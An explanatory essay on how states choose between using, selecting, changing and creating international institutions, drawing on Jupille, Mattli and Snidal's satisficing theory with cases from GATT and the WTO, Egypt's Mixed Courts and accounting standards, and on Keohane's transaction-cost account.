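# How states choose between using, adapting, replacing and creating international institutions

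## The four options and what makes them different

International institutions are sets of rules that states have agreed on. Some are run by an organization, such as the World Health Organization (WHO), with members, a permanent staff and a way of taking decisions. Others consist only of a shared text and a yearly meeting. States have founded hundreds of institutions since the early nineteenth century, so a new cross-border problem usually arises where some rules already exist. Governments therefore have to decide what to do with existing institutions, a decision political scientists call institutional choice.

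Suppose doctors in several countries report an unknown virus in the same week. Health ministers can hand the matter to the WHO and work under its existing rules. If more than one body could deal with it, they can pick the one that suits them best. They can also rewrite the WHO's founding treaty to expand what it can do, or they can create a new body. Jupille, Mattli and Snidal, in *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce* (2013), call these options use, select, change and create. Jupille and Snidal had sketched the scheme in a 2006 working paper, *The Choice of International Institutions*. The scheme assumes that governments want to cooperate and covers only their choice of institution, so it has little to offer on governments that act alone or do nothing.

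### Use, selection, change and creation

Use means taking a problem to the focal institution, the body that everyone already expects to handle it. In an example from Jupille and colleagues, an outbreak of a disease like SARS, the respiratory illness that spread across Asia and beyond in 2002 and 2003, goes quickly to the WHO. Similarly, a threat to global security usually goes first to the United Nations Security Council. Use also includes every decision that members make under the existing rules and the small adjustments they make as they learn what works. Jupille and colleagues expect use to be the most common choice.

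Selection is possible when several existing bodies could plausibly handle the problem. In the same book's example, a trade dispute within North America could go to either the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) or the World Trade Organization (WTO), and each government would push for the one more likely to favor it. This is usually called forum shopping. The three governments replaced NAFTA with a new agreement in 2020, but they can still choose between a regional forum and a global one.

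Change means altering the higher-order rules that establish an institution and fix its powers. EU members change the institution when they revise its treaties and use it when they adopt a regulation under those treaties. The distinction depends on the level of the rule rather than its practical effects, so a regulation counts as use even if it costs firms and governments far more than a treaty amendment does.

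Creation means founding a new institution because no existing one fits the problem or can be altered to fit. Jupille and colleagues think it is rare and most likely after a breakdown or a major crisis. Their example is the period after the Second World War, when governments created the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank, NATO and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Each of the four options takes more effort and carries more risk than the one before. *International institutional choice* (2013), the theory chapter of the same book, predicts that the worse the existing institutions suit a problem, the more likely governments are to accept the more demanding and riskier options. Whether governments work through the four options in that order is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

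### Replacement

Jupille and colleagues describe creating an institution as replacing one set of rules with another, because they think some rules always exist already. That wording obscures whether the older institutions survive, which matters in practice. In 1999 governments founded the Financial Stability Forum, a meeting place for financial authorities, although the IMF, the World Bank and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) were all available, as Abbott and Faude point out in *Low-Cost Institutions* (2020). All three older bodies continued to operate. When governments founded the WTO in 1995, they wound up GATT as an organization and transferred its work and assets to the new body. It is clearer to call the Forum a case of creation alone, and to reserve "replacement" for cases where a new body is created and the old one then lapses or is absorbed.

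*Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2023) examines how often international organizations that end leave a successor. It starts with 534 organizations founded since 1815 and keeps the 153 that had a wide membership, strong institutions or at least 50 staff. Of these, 26 had ended. The paper scores each of the 26 from 0 to 3 on two measures: legal and institutional continuity, meaning whether another body took over its functions, structure or legal standing, and assets such as buildings, archives and personnel. Other institutions had fully replaced or absorbed nine of them, including GATT. Twelve survived in part. Five left nothing behind, including the Warsaw Pact and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organization.

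The League of Nations falls in the middle group. The UN Charter does not mention it, but the UN inherited its palace in Geneva and about 200 of its officials. Dijkstra and colleagues chose large organizations partly because these were the most likely to have successors, so small ones may well disappear more completely. They also counted only organizations that ended, so the figures cannot show how often governments chose to reform a failing organization instead.

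Researchers disagree about when an institution has been replaced. Dijkstra and colleagues found that the two main datasets on dead organizations differ on the fate of about a fifth of them. The International Office of Public Hygiene, an early health body, is coded as dead in one and as replaced in the other. The WHO's constitution does not mention the office, which supports the first coding, but the conference that adopted the constitution in July 1946 also adopted a protocol the same day that transferred the office's duties to the WHO. The codings are reversed for the League of Nations, although the legal facts are much the same. Claims that states "usually" or "rarely" replace their institutions may therefore depend on whether replacement is judged by the legal texts or by who took over the work.

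### Where the borders blur

Jupille and colleagues concede that there are "no bright lines" between their four categories. Each time governments use an institution, they slightly change what others expect of it, and a new institution built from old parts can look like a drastic reform. The OECD, for example, could reasonably be classed as change, creation or replacement. Its 1960 convention "reconstituted" an existing European organization, widened its mandate and brought in the United States as a member.

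The line between using an institution and changing it is also hard to draw. In 2005, after SARS, the WHO's members rewrote the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting outbreaks, through the organization's assembly and without amending its constitution. By analogy with an EU regulation, this counts as use, but it changed governments' obligations to one another during an epidemic more than many treaty revisions would have.

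A rough way to tell the four options apart is to look at the founding document. It stays the same under use and selection, members rewrite it under change, and states write a new one under creation. This test doesn't settle how to classify the OECD, but it works for most cases and draws attention to the step governments find hardest, which is writing or rewriting that document.

### Treaty bodies, informal bodies and regime complexes

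A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law once they have ratified it, or formally consented to it, often after a vote in parliament. An organization's founding treaty usually also sets out its mandate, voting rule and secretariat. The mandate is the list of tasks and powers that the members give the organization. The voting rule fixes how many members, or which ones, must agree before a decision stands. In the Security Council, for example, a substantive resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from any of the five permanent members. The secretariat is the permanent staff who prepare meetings and continue the work between them. Many secretariats are tiny, while others employ thousands. The Loop's *Trump's 'America First' approach has targeted international institutions* notes that member states hesitate to dissolve organizations with large secretariats,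 whose officials hold much of the expertise, and that in a sample of 150 organizations, only four with large bureaucracies have disappeared since 1815.

The standard definition researchers use for a formal organization is easy to meet. Correlates of War is a long-running project that lists such organizations, and its coding manual, *IGO codebook v2.1*, requires at least three member states, a plenary session at least once every ten years, and a permanent secretariat with a headquarters.

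Informal bodies deliberately do without a treaty or a secretariat. Vabulas and Snidal (2020), in *Cooperation under Autonomy*, define them by three features: high-level representatives of three or more states take part, they share explicit expectations without a treaty, and they meet repeatedly without a secretariat. Examples include the G20, a group of large economies, and the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose 35 members follow a common export policy for missile parts although they are not legally bound to. Vabulas and Snidal found 149 bodies that met all three conditions. They also list 235 "close calls", which suggests that many bodies fall between formal and informal. For example, the Asia-Pacific Group has a secretariat but no treaty, while the Euro Group has had a treaty but no secretariat since 2009.

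*The New Terrain of Global Governance* counts an organization as informal if states founded it with a non-binding instrument. It finds that informal organizations make up a third of all those now operating and are similar in size to formal ones. Vabulas and Snidal use a stricter definition and find that informal organizations are typically smaller. The different definitions probably explain much of the disagreement.

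In *Choosing low-cost institutions in global governance* (2020), Abbott and Faude expect states to create new institutions more readily than the "last resort" view allows, because informal bodies are easier to set up and to leave. But members of an informal body cannot use it to adopt legally binding rules or to set up strong monitoring and enforcement, so Abbott and Faude consider it a poor choice for a field like trade, where each government gains by cheating while the others comply.

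There are so many bodies of both kinds that their remits overlap. *The Rise of International Regime Complexity* (Alter and Raustiala, 2018) defines a regime complex as a set of "nonhierarchical" institutions whose remits partly overlap, with at least two international agreements or authorities among them. The regime complex for AIDS includes the WHO, a joint UN program, an African Union initiative and the Gates Foundation. The one for refugees includes the UN refugee agency, the World Bank, the Security Council and the conventions on labor migration.

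The most important word in the definition is "nonhierarchical". A court or legislature can settle which of two conflicting rules prevails within a country, but there is no agreed way to do this between countries. Article 103 of the UN Charter gives the Charter priority over other treaties, but the EU's Court of Justice has insisted that EU law and human rights obligations come first. So a government that dislikes a decision in one forum can try to revise or undercut it in another. Selection depends on this overlap between institutions, creation adds to it, and full replacement keeps it from growing.

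### What hangs on the choice

Governments that take a problem to an existing body accept its voting rule. In *The Institutional Dynamics of Global Governance in Hard Times*, Faude and Karlsrud (2025) report that in 2024 the Security Council held a record number of meetings but passed the fewest resolutions since 1991. Informal bodies typically have no formal vote to record, which makes frank talk easier but leaves outsiders with less information.

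The options also differ in cost. Members of a treaty organization pay for a permanent staff. Members of an informal one often take turns running it, as in the G20, which rotates its chair. Australia and France host the yearly sessions of the Australia Group, an export-control body. When states replace an institution, someone may also have to pay its debts. UNESCO took over the functions and archives of the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics but refused its staff, who would have strained the budget.

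How quickly states can adapt an institution depends on how hard its rules are to change. Amending a founding treaty commonly takes consensus or a heavily qualified majority. Faude and Karlsrud overstate the difficulty when they conclude that timely adaptation of formal organizations is "virtually impossible", since EU members have revised their treaties several times, though the EU is a small and unusually close group. Their weaker point, that unchanged rules have less effect as the world changes, is easier to accept. They call this drift.

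The options also differ in whom they leave out. Founders of a new body can choose its members. The Food and Agriculture Organization began without Italy, which had sponsored its predecessor in Rome. Faude and Karlsrud report the argument that the United States has moved away from the WTO and toward smaller clubs such as the G7 because the clubs exclude other states. Informal bodies can also exclude national legislatures, which have no treaty to ratify, and this strengthens ministers and presidents relative to them.

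Two institutions with identical members may reach different results. Alter and Raustiala compare two kinds of institution. One has an economic mandate, a staff of economists and regular contact with industry. The other has an environmental mandate and many civil society groups at its meetings. The same states, reading the same rule, are likely to decide differently in each.

Some explanations of how governments choose among the four options assume that they choose carefully. Others assume that officials have limited time and information, so they may settle for the first arrangement that is good enough. Negotiating, ratifying and running an agreement takes time and money, which favors using bodies that already exist. Governments also can't easily recover the money and expertise they have put into an organization, and they have more reason to keep using it if much of that investment can serve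 a new purpose. Control over votes, agenda and membership gives some states a reason to keep business where it is and others a reason to move it. *Your Place or Mine?* (Urpelainen and Van de Graaf 2014) partly attributes overlapping institutions to cases where opposing interests have captured the main institution on an issue. Finally, a government that can go elsewhere may win reforms just by threatening to do so.

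## Searching outward from the existing body

Jupille and colleagues base their theory on the assumption that officials have too little time and information to compare every possible response. They treat governments as boundedly rational, meaning that governments pursue their interests but cannot foresee all the consequences of every choice. Such a government accepts an option that is good enough and stops looking, which the American social scientist Herbert Simon called "satisficing" in the 1950s.

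### How the search proceeds

Officials start with the institutions that exist when the problem appears. They first ask whether the focal institution would produce results above a minimum threshold. If it would, they use it without evaluating the alternatives. If not, they look for another existing body that reaches the threshold. If none does, they ask whether members could change the rules of an existing body enough to reach it. They consider creating a new body only if that fails too. Jupille and colleagues call this procedure folding the decision tree forward, because officials start from the current situation and look only as far down the branches as they need to.

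In rational design, by contrast, officials list the options, work out where each would lead, and reason back from the outcomes to the best first step, a method game theorists call backward induction. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, argue that states shape institutions to solve particular cooperation problems. They explain five features of institutions (membership, scope, centralization, control and flexibility) by four characteristics of the problem: how many states it involves, how hard an agreement would be to enforce, how sharply states disagree over dividing the gains, and how uncertain they are. For example, states that want different things can widen the scope of the talks so that each can trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another. States that can't tell whether others are complying can hand inspections to a central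 agency, as they did with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

This asks a lot of officials, because a thorough designer would have to anticipate how people might get around the rules of every institution under consideration. Koremenos and colleagues take an example from research on airlines, where governments that want an effective agreement on fares must also stop airlines from competing through better food or more comfortable seats. They accept that many designs fail because states misread their circumstances or make mistakes. They also allow that a good design can emerge through learning and imitation, and that its members may benefit from it without having planned it.

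Other political scientists start from path dependence, the idea that early and sometimes accidental choices limit later ones. On this view, a body can survive because people have built their plans and habits around it, whether or not it suits the problem. Jupille and colleagues place their theory between rational design and path dependence, and admit that they describe both in extreme form. Like path dependence theorists, they expect governments to stay with the bodies they have inherited. But they also expect governments to keep checking whether a body still reaches the threshold, and to leave it when it clearly doesn't.

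The theories also share authors. Snidal co-wrote both the 2001 article and the 2013 book, and Mattli wrote about private arbitration for *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), the *International Organization* issue that introduced the approach. The book keeps the idea that states pursue goals but drops the assumption that they can calculate so far ahead.

### An example with numbers

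Suppose that, after subtracting the costs of negotiating and running each arrangement, a government would gain 4 from using the focal institution, 6 from selecting another existing body, 7 from changing one and 9 from creating a new one. A government that compares all four options creates a new body.

A satisficer takes the options in order and accepts the first whose payoff reaches its threshold. What it chooses therefore depends on how much it demands:

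| Threshold | Options it examines | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | use | use | 4 |
| 5 | use, select | select | 6 |
| 6.5 | use, select, change | change | 7 |
| 8 | all four | create | 9 |

With a threshold of 5, the government rejects the focal institution, finds another body worth 6 and stops. This is 3 less than the best option, and the government may never learn this because it didn't consider creating a new institution. With a threshold of 3, it stays with the focal institution and ends up 5 below the best option. A crisis that raises the threshold to 8 makes the first three options unacceptable and leads the government to create a new institution.

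A crisis can also work by lowering payoffs. Suppose a scandal cuts the value of the focal institution from 4 to 1 while the threshold stays at 3. The government then moves to the neighboring body worth 6 and has no reason to search further. If a war wrecks all the existing bodies, leaving none to select or change, even a government with a threshold of 3 creates a new one. So when only one institution fails, governments should normally move to another. They create a new one only after a general collapse or a sharp rise in what they demand.

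The order of search matters as much as the threshold. A government with a threshold of 5 that looked at creation first would accept it and get 9. Jupille and colleagues put creation last because of its cost and risk. In Abbott and Faude's view, it need not be a last resort, and the rapid growth of informal institutions since the 1990s, which Abbott and Biersteker describe in *Informal Governance in World Politics*, supports this.

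### What the theory predicts

Because governments search this way, Jupille and colleagues expect use to be common and creation rare. This way of searching also implies that searches reaching change or creation will be slow and difficult. Dissatisfied governments would try small steps before large ones and tolerate arrangements that an outside observer could easily improve. According to Jupille and colleagues, standard theories of international institutions instead imply that governments facing a new problem move quickly and directly to an efficient new arrangement.

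Jupille and colleagues also predict that governments may agree more easily when they cannot foresee who will gain more, and then fight over the shares later. Suppose two governments can sign an agreement worth 10 in total. If both know that one will get 8 and the other 2, the second is likely to hold out for a better split. If neither can tell who will get the 8, each may expect about 5, and they may sign quickly, then fight once the shares become clear. The book's *Conclusion* (2013) reports that governments that did not foresee how unequal the results would be agreed fairly easily and then had contentious arguments over revision. Limited foresight can also lead two governments to miss a large, evenly shared gain that fully informed ones would have taken at once.

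### Trade rules from Havana to the WTO

The best-known case in the book is the trade system that governments built after the depression and the Second World War. They planned an International Trade Organization (ITO) as the counterpart of the IMF and the World Bank, and finished negotiating its charter at Havana in March 1948. Meanwhile, a smaller group had agreed on GATT, a temporary treaty to cut tariffs. According to *A Multilateral Alternative*, GATT came into force on January 1, 1948, almost three months before governments signed the Havana charter. The ITO never opened. In *The International Trade Organization*, Toye blames domestic opposition in the United States, which by the end of 1950 had led the Truman administration to stop seeking approval from Congress.

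*Building Theseus' ship* (2013), Jupille and colleagues' chapter on this episode, dates the rejection of the ITO to 1948. Toye's later date arguably suits their theory better, because by the end of 1950 GATT had been operating for almost three years. The American government was therefore abandoning an ambitious organization when it already had a modest one that worked. GATT's members deliberately kept it weak, and it turned out to be good enough.

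The order of events fits the theory less well. Governments tried the most ambitious option first and ended up with a weak one, whereas under the theory they would start with what exists and work up. Jupille and colleagues can reply that the depression and the war had left little to start from, so governments could be expected to go straight to creation. But most of what happened next depended on Congress, and a hostile legislature could have blocked the ITO whether governments were satisficing or carefully comparing outcomes.

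A deliberate move to a stronger body in the 1950s, once GATT's limits were plain, would have counted against the theory. Governments attempted this in 1955, when they drafted an Organization for Trade Cooperation to administer GATT. The Eisenhower administration supported it, but Congress never approved it, so GATT carried on as before. Jupille and colleagues would predict that outcome, but the cause was different, because several governments had looked beyond GATT and found an option they preferred, which was then blocked.

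Developing countries were less satisfied with GATT from early on, because its tariff bargaining did little for exporters of raw materials. In 1964 they won the creation of the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), whose mandate they preferred. GATT's members added a chapter on development to the agreement in 1965. The theory can explain why dissatisfied governments searched further than satisfied ones, but it less easily explains why the new body came before the change to the old one. UNCTAD's creation plausibly pushed GATT's members to act, in which case creating a new institution was partly a way to change the existing one.

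Other problems followed the expected sequence more closely. As tariffs fell, barriers such as product standards and government purchasing rules mattered more. Governments discussed these barriers in the OECD as well as in GATT, and in the Tokyo Round of GATT talks (1973–79) they agreed on codes that bound only the countries that signed them. The United States then wanted GATT to cover trade in services, such as banking and insurance, while many developing countries thought that it belonged in UNCTAD. The Uruguay Round, which opened in 1986, eventually produced an agreement on services within the new WTO. Each of these steps was small compared with founding a separate body for each issue.

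Medhora, in *Conclusion*, quotes John W. Evans, an American trade official who thought the Kennedy Round of the 1960s might prove to be "the twilight of the GATT". That round ended in 1967, and GATT lasted almost three more decades. In *Commercial complexity and institutional choice in the GATT era* (2013), Jupille and colleagues, who regard the WTO as a better design for managing world trade, emphasize that states took nearly fifty years to turn GATT into the WTO. A government that regularly compared all the options would probably have acted sooner, unless switching costs were very high.

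GATT's replacement by the WTO is harder to fit into the scheme. Jupille and colleagues expect creation to follow a breakdown or a major crisis, but no war or depression led to the change in 1995. They compare the trade system to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced every plank until people asked whether it was still the same ship. Many parts of GATT survive in the WTO, including the text of the agreement, but the WTO has its own founding treaty and much stronger procedures for settling disputes. They index the same two pages on the WTO under both change and creation. The prediction about crises survives if the WTO counts as change, but it has an important exception if the WTO counts as creation, which is where the founding-document test puts it.

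Another possible explanation of the timing is power. The United States and the European Community left the old GATT when they joined the WTO, and the negotiators had made the new rules a single package. A country that refused the package could therefore lose its guaranteed access to the two largest markets. Whatever its government thought of the old GATT, it had to compare the WTO with this much worse alternative.

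### The Mixed Courts of Egypt

Jupille and colleagues found a less familiar case in nineteenth-century Egypt. Egypt formally belonged to the Ottoman Empire, where old treaties known as the capitulations made foreigners answerable to courts run by their own consuls. A plaintiff had to sue in the court of the defendant's nationality, so a merchant with debtors from three countries could need three courts, each applying its own law.

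This was tolerable while the foreign community was small. But Alexandria grew from about 40,000 people early in the century to 280,000 in 1873, and merchants had been calling for a common system of courts since mid-century. In 1861 Egypt adopted the Ottoman model of mixed commercial courts, but these did little to help. Nubar Pasha, an Egyptian minister, spent years negotiating a replacement with the foreign powers, and France held out longest. The Mixed Courts finally opened in 1876 to hear civil and commercial cases involving foreigners. The long delay and the failure of the 1861 courts are consistent with the idea that governments create a new body only after lesser remedies have failed.

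The courts survived the British occupation of 1882, the First World War and the depression, and closed in 1949. The bench grew from 25 judges to 70 in fifty years, and by the mid-1920s the courts were deciding nearly 24,000 cases a year. They otherwise changed very little, even though Britain had the means and a motive to change them. In 1896, for instance, they ordered the British-controlled Egyptian government to repay money it had taken from a debt reserve to finance a campaign in the Sudan.

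The case would have counted against the theory if governments had set up the courts while the consular system was working tolerably, or if Britain had quickly replaced them after 1882. Neither happened. However, the courts rested on agreements with many foreign powers, and Britain could not rewrite these alone, so one could have predicted the courts' long survival from veto power without assuming satisficing.

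Historians of the mixed courts pay more attention to whose interests the courts protected. Erpelding (2024), in *Colonial-Era Mixed Courts and Post-World War I Mixed Arbitral Tribunals*, traces them to a form of colonial domination and calls them "always controversial". In an encyclopedia entry, Erpelding adds that Egypt's were formally domestic courts, but most of their judges were foreign and their mission was to protect foreigners' treaty rights against the Egyptian state. Their domestic status raises doubt about calling them an international institution, although the treaties behind them make the label reasonable. Brown (2009), in *The Precarious Life and Slow Death of the Mixed Courts of Egypt*, sees them as one of the first steps in a wider effort by Middle Eastern states to strengthen and centralize their legal systems, often on European models. On this reading, Egypt's rulers had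 a reason to want the courts that had little to do with the merchants' complaints.

The courts were good enough, if at all, only for the foreign powers. According to the encyclopedia entry *Mixed Courts*, Khedive Ismail, the ruler who approved the courts, soon lost there to his foreign creditors. He apparently misjudged who would gain, the kind of error that Jupille and colleagues expect of boundedly rational governments. But the case does not fit the pattern of quick agreement and bitter revision, because the negotiations were slow and there was little revision afterwards. The foreign powers did not agree to give up their privileges until 1937, fifteen years after Britain recognized Egypt's independence, and they kept the courts open for another twelve years.

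### Accounting standards

The book's case from modern finance concerns the rules companies follow when reporting profits, debts and assets. Investors have trouble comparing firms that follow different national rules. When the German carmaker Daimler-Benz listed its shares in New York in 1993, it reported a profit under German rules and a loss under American ones for the same period.

Jupille and colleagues compare four forums that could have set common rules. The United Nations appointed experts in the 1970s to work out what multinational companies should disclose. The OECD, whose members were home to most of those companies, issued its own guidelines. After hard bargaining between supporters of the British and continental accounting traditions, the European Community passed directives that member states had to write into national law. The fourth was the International Accounting Standards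 Committee (IASC), a private body that professional accountants had set up in 1973 and to which no government belonged.

Regulators came to favor the private body's standards during the 1990s. In 2001 its backers reorganized it as the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), with a smaller and more professional board, and from 2005 the EU required companies listed on its stock exchanges to use the standards in their group accounts. The case thus moved from selection to change, without the creation of a new intergovernmental body. *Institutional choice in global accounting governance* (2013), the chapter on this case, claims that the theory performs well on these choices, including some surprising ones.

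Most surprisingly, governments passed over three public forums for a private one. *Global Private Governance* (Mattli and Büthe 2006) describes the rise of such private bodies, whose rules take effect because others recognize their authority. It also notes that domestic administrative law constrains bodies with this kind of power. An international committee of experts does not face the same constraints, so officials who chose it took a risk that a cautious satisficer might have avoided. But the IASC had much of the relevant expertise, which made it attractive to anyone who needed to act quickly.

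The theory would have looked weak here if governments had founded a new treaty organization for accounting while a serviceable committee already existed. The case shows less clearly how governments choose among forums. The four forums favored different countries and traditions, and a government that picks the one whose rules suit it best is comparing them, at least at that stage. Jupille and colleagues say that states settle on the first satisfactory choice in the sequence of four options, but they leave open whether a state that has reached selection takes the first acceptable forum or compares them all to find the most favorable. With four forums, the two procedures can give quite different results.

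During the 2008 financial crisis, European governments pressed the IASB to loosen its rules on valuing assets at current market prices, and it did so within weeks. In 2009 the body that oversees the IASB added a monitoring board of public regulators. Governments kept the institution and adjusted it, which fits the prediction of small steps. The case also shows that a severe crisis does not reliably lead governments to create a new institution. The United States kept its own standards for American companies, a choice that lies outside the theory's scope.

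### How well the cases test the theory

The choice of cases limits what the book can prove. Jupille and colleagues acknowledge that the GATT and WTO case is not a strong independent test, because it was so familiar that it shaped the theory from the start. The Mixed Courts are better evidence in this respect. But the book concentrates on commerce and on important events, while the theory's most basic prediction, that states most often use existing institutions, is about uneventful periods. To test it, a researcher would have to list the problems governments faced and record what they did about each one.

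A count of institutions cannot show how readily states create new ones when problems arise. Dijkstra and colleagues used a list of 534 organizations, which works out to between two and three foundings a year. That is rare if governments dealt with thousands of cross-border problems in the same period, but fairly common if they dealt with a few hundred. Problems are much harder to list than organizations, partly because a problem that an existing body handles routinely leaves little trace.

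Events since the book came out help test its theory, because they could not have been picked to fit it. In December 2019 the WTO's appeals court could no longer hear new cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges. In 2020 the EU, China and other members set up a stopgap for appeals under the WTO's existing arbitration rules instead of founding a new court. They took only a small step despite having good reason to be unhappy, which counts in the theory's favor.

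The theory faces another difficulty when governments disagree about which body is focal. Jupille and colleagues assume that everyone knows which body should handle a new virus or a security threat, but governments disagreed about exactly this in the dispute over services. Officials who called services a trade matter started their search at GATT, while those who called them a development matter started at UNCTAD. The theory gives a different prediction for each starting point and no way to predict which will prevail. Jupille and colleagues reply that a body can be focal for some governments and not for others, and that this varies over time and by issue. That is realistic, but it means the theory makes a separate prediction for each state instead of one for states in general.

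The decision tree predicts each government's choice separately, but governments have to decide jointly. With the payoffs from the example, a government with a threshold of 3 would be content with the focal institution, while a neighbor with a threshold of 5 would want to move to another body. The tree doesn't determine which of them gives way. Jupille and colleagues acknowledge that they discuss mostly individual decisions, and argue that bounded rationality is even more appropriate when several governments bargain, because calculation gets harder. That argument supports their assumption about how governments think, but it doesn't explain how bargaining between them is resolved.

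Critics can also object that a government's threshold can be inferred only from its decision. With the payoffs above, a government that chooses change must have a threshold above 6 and no higher than 7, but nobody could have known this beforehand. An observer who infers a new threshold from each decision can explain any outcome, because the existing body will always seem to have been good enough when governments stay and to have fallen short when they leave.

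The objection is serious, but the theory still rules out some choices, provided that researchers can estimate payoffs independently. If the payoff from change were 5 in the example, below the 6 available from selection, no threshold could lead a satisficer to choose it. *How States Cooperate*, Tsingou's (2014) review of the book, lists conditions for moving to the next option that are easier to observe. Governments move on when existing arrangements are inadequate, but also when a body is unwilling to take on a new issue or unable to adapt. Researchers could look for a refusal in a governing council's minutes, and for a missing legal power in the founding treaty, before they know what governments chose.

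Reviewers and other scholars have mostly welcomed the attempt to find a middle position. Tsingou calls the framework thorough and credits it with avoiding the determinism of path dependence. Charles Lipson, who co-wrote the original article on rational design, praised the book by Jupille and colleagues for identifying "specific, predictable circumstances" in which states try to craft new institutions. His endorsement, written for the publisher, is weak evidence that the predictions hold, but it suggests that he saw the book as a refinement of his approach.

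The hardest problem is telling a satisficer from a careful calculator who faces high costs. Suppose the costs of changing a body and of creating one each rise by 4, so that the net payoffs fall to 3 and 5. A government that compares all the options now selects the existing body, worth 6, as does the satisficer with a threshold of 5. Koremenos and colleagues stated in 2001 that the costs of making and running an agreement do not imply bounded rationality, so their theory is also compatible with loyalty to old institutions. The two explanations differ in what officials knew when they chose. If the records show that officials had estimated the cost of a new body and rejected it, they were calculating, whereas officials who never asked about the cost were satisficing.

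## The cost of negotiating, founding and running an institution

Governments that compare their options carefully may still keep an existing institution, because creating a new one takes money and time and limits their freedom of action. The American political scientist Robert Keohane set out the best-known version of this argument in *After Hegemony* (1984). He wanted to explain why the trade and monetary institutions that the United States had sponsored after 1945 outlasted its dominance of the world economy, and he argued that they make it easier for governments to reach further agreements.

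### Why the next agreement costs less

Transaction costs are the costs of making a deal, as opposed to the cost of whatever the deal is about. They include finding partners, bargaining, writing the terms and checking that everyone keeps to them. Keohane illustrates their importance with an example from the economist Ronald Coase. Soot from a paint factory dirties the washing at a laundry next door. The laundry could dry its washing indoors for $20,000, and the factory could stop the soot for $10,000. Even if the law allows the factory to pollute, the laundry can pay it $15,000 to clean up, which leaves each of them $5,000 better off. The law therefore affects who pays, but not whether the soot stops.

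Coase's result depends on three conditions: clear rules about who is liable for what, perfect information, and no transaction costs. World politics meets none of them. Keohane therefore argues that governments will miss deals that would benefit all of them, and that they have a reason to build institutions that supply some of what is missing. In the soot example, the two firms can gain $10,000 between them, so they will not make a deal if lawyers, meetings and inspections cost $12,000. A standing forum that cuts that cost to $3,000 makes the deal worthwhile.

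These institutions, which Keohane calls "regimes", save costs in several ways. Members settle the basic rules once instead of renegotiating them for each new question. A secretariat arranges the meetings and gives all members much the same information. Officials who meet regularly learn which governments keep their word. Governments can also trade concessions more easily across issues that belong to the same institution. Their ministries tend to cover the same groups of issues, so one ministry often handles both sides of the trade. Ministries usually resist giving something up so that another ministry can gain.

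The savings from an institution grow with the number of issues. Suppose a separate agreement costs 4 to negotiate, while an institution costs 15 to set up and then 1 for each agreement made under it. Three issues cost 12 with separate agreements and 18 within the institution. Five cost 20 either way, and ten cost 40 with separate agreements and 25 within the institution. Separate agreements can also contradict one another. Checking ten of them for conflicts may require comparing 45 pairs, while checking each against one common set of rules takes ten comparisons. Keohane therefore expects more demand for institutions where issues are closely connected, and thinks one-off agreements may be good enough where they are not.

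This is a strong reason to take a new problem to an existing institution, but an institution lowers the cost only of agreements that fit its principles and raises the cost of those that conflict with them. For example, two GATT members that gave each other special tariffs outside the permitted exceptions would have violated GATT, and other members could have retaliated. A problem that calls for rules at odds with an institution's principles may therefore cost more to handle there than in a new one.

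The obstacles to cooperation that make institutions useful also make them hard to found. Keohane concludes that regimes are easier to maintain than to create. Creating them may take a dominant state, as with the IMF and GATT, or a sudden crisis, as with the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries founded in 1974 after an oil shock. He compares this to the economist Oliver Williamson's model of firms that coordinate instead of competing. The firms can settle at a high or a low level of cooperation, and reaching the high level takes much better conditions than staying there. If institutions work the same way, some survive in conditions under which their members would never have founded them. Members' past investments in an institution also help it survive.

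### Agreements built on earlier agreements

Rational design theory explains the terms of an agreement by the problem it addresses. Copelovitch and Putnam (2014), in *Design in Context*, argue that this leaves out what they call institutional context, meaning whether the prospective partners have or have had agreements with each other. They reason that if governments design agreements deliberately so that each can trust the other's promises, as the theory assumes, then terms that have worked before should influence the terms of the next agreement.

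Two governments that have inspected each other's factories for ten years under an arms treaty may decide to limit a second weapon. They already know whether the inspectors got in and how often the two sides quarreled. They might copy the old inspection clause, which saves bargaining over a new one, or they might trust each other enough to accept a lighter one. Two other governments with the same weapon but no shared history have to start from the beginning, and may well want stricter terms. The same problem can therefore lead to different treaties, which a theory based only on the problem would not predict.

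Governments that already have many agreements with each other tend to get along, though, so a second negotiation may be easy more because of good relations than because of the first treaty. A convincing test has to compare pairs of governments that are on similar terms but differ in their past agreements.

According to *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016), 500 new international agreements entered into force in 2013 and governments modified another 248. The total in force, including updates, is close to 200,000. The two-to-one ratio of new to modified agreements is compatible with the idea that creating institutions is rare and difficult, because most treaties set up no organization and many depend on rules that the parties already share. For example, a deal between the United States, Japan and the European Community to cut one tariff relied on GATT's principles, an arrangement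 that Keohane calls nesting. The figures therefore fit his view that existing institutions make agreements easier to reach, but they don't show how many of the 500 founded a new institution.

### Six costs and who bears them

Bargaining is the first burden on governments. When they use an existing body, they argue only about the problem. When they choose among several bodies, they also argue about where to discuss it. Changing a body means reopening its founding rules, which lets members bring up old grievances unrelated to the new problem. The founders of a treaty body must settle matters such as who may join, how members vote, who pays and where the staff will sit, while the founders of an informal body can leave most of these open.

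Only treaties need ratification, so governments can use or select an existing body without going back to their parliaments unless the result is a treaty. Amending a founding treaty or adopting a new one usually requires ratification, which is why the US Congress could stop the International Trade Organization after its charter was complete. An informal body needs no ratification.

Governments pay for an institution's staff and meetings every year, whether they created it or inherited it. Miquel Muñoz, Rachel Thrasher and Adil Najam counted the days taken up by the most important meetings under the leading environmental treaties. According to a summary by the Pardee Center, a research institute at Boston University, the total was 1,626 days over the period studied, and the load settled at about 115 days and 185 decisions a year. If none of the meetings overlapped, an official who attended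 them all would be away for nearly half of the working year. Members must also keep agreeing to pay. *Follow the Money*, a study of budget talks in environmental treaties and intergovernmental science bodies, describes the small group of delegates who settle the budget at each conference. If they fail, the secretariat's staff are not paid and the next meeting does not happen.

Informal bodies avoid some of these expenses by passing them to their members. The Alliance of Small Island States, a group of countries exposed to rising seas, works out of the UN mission of whichever country holds the chair. Vabulas and Snidal (2011), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, point out the drawback that a rotating host often wants more say over the agenda.

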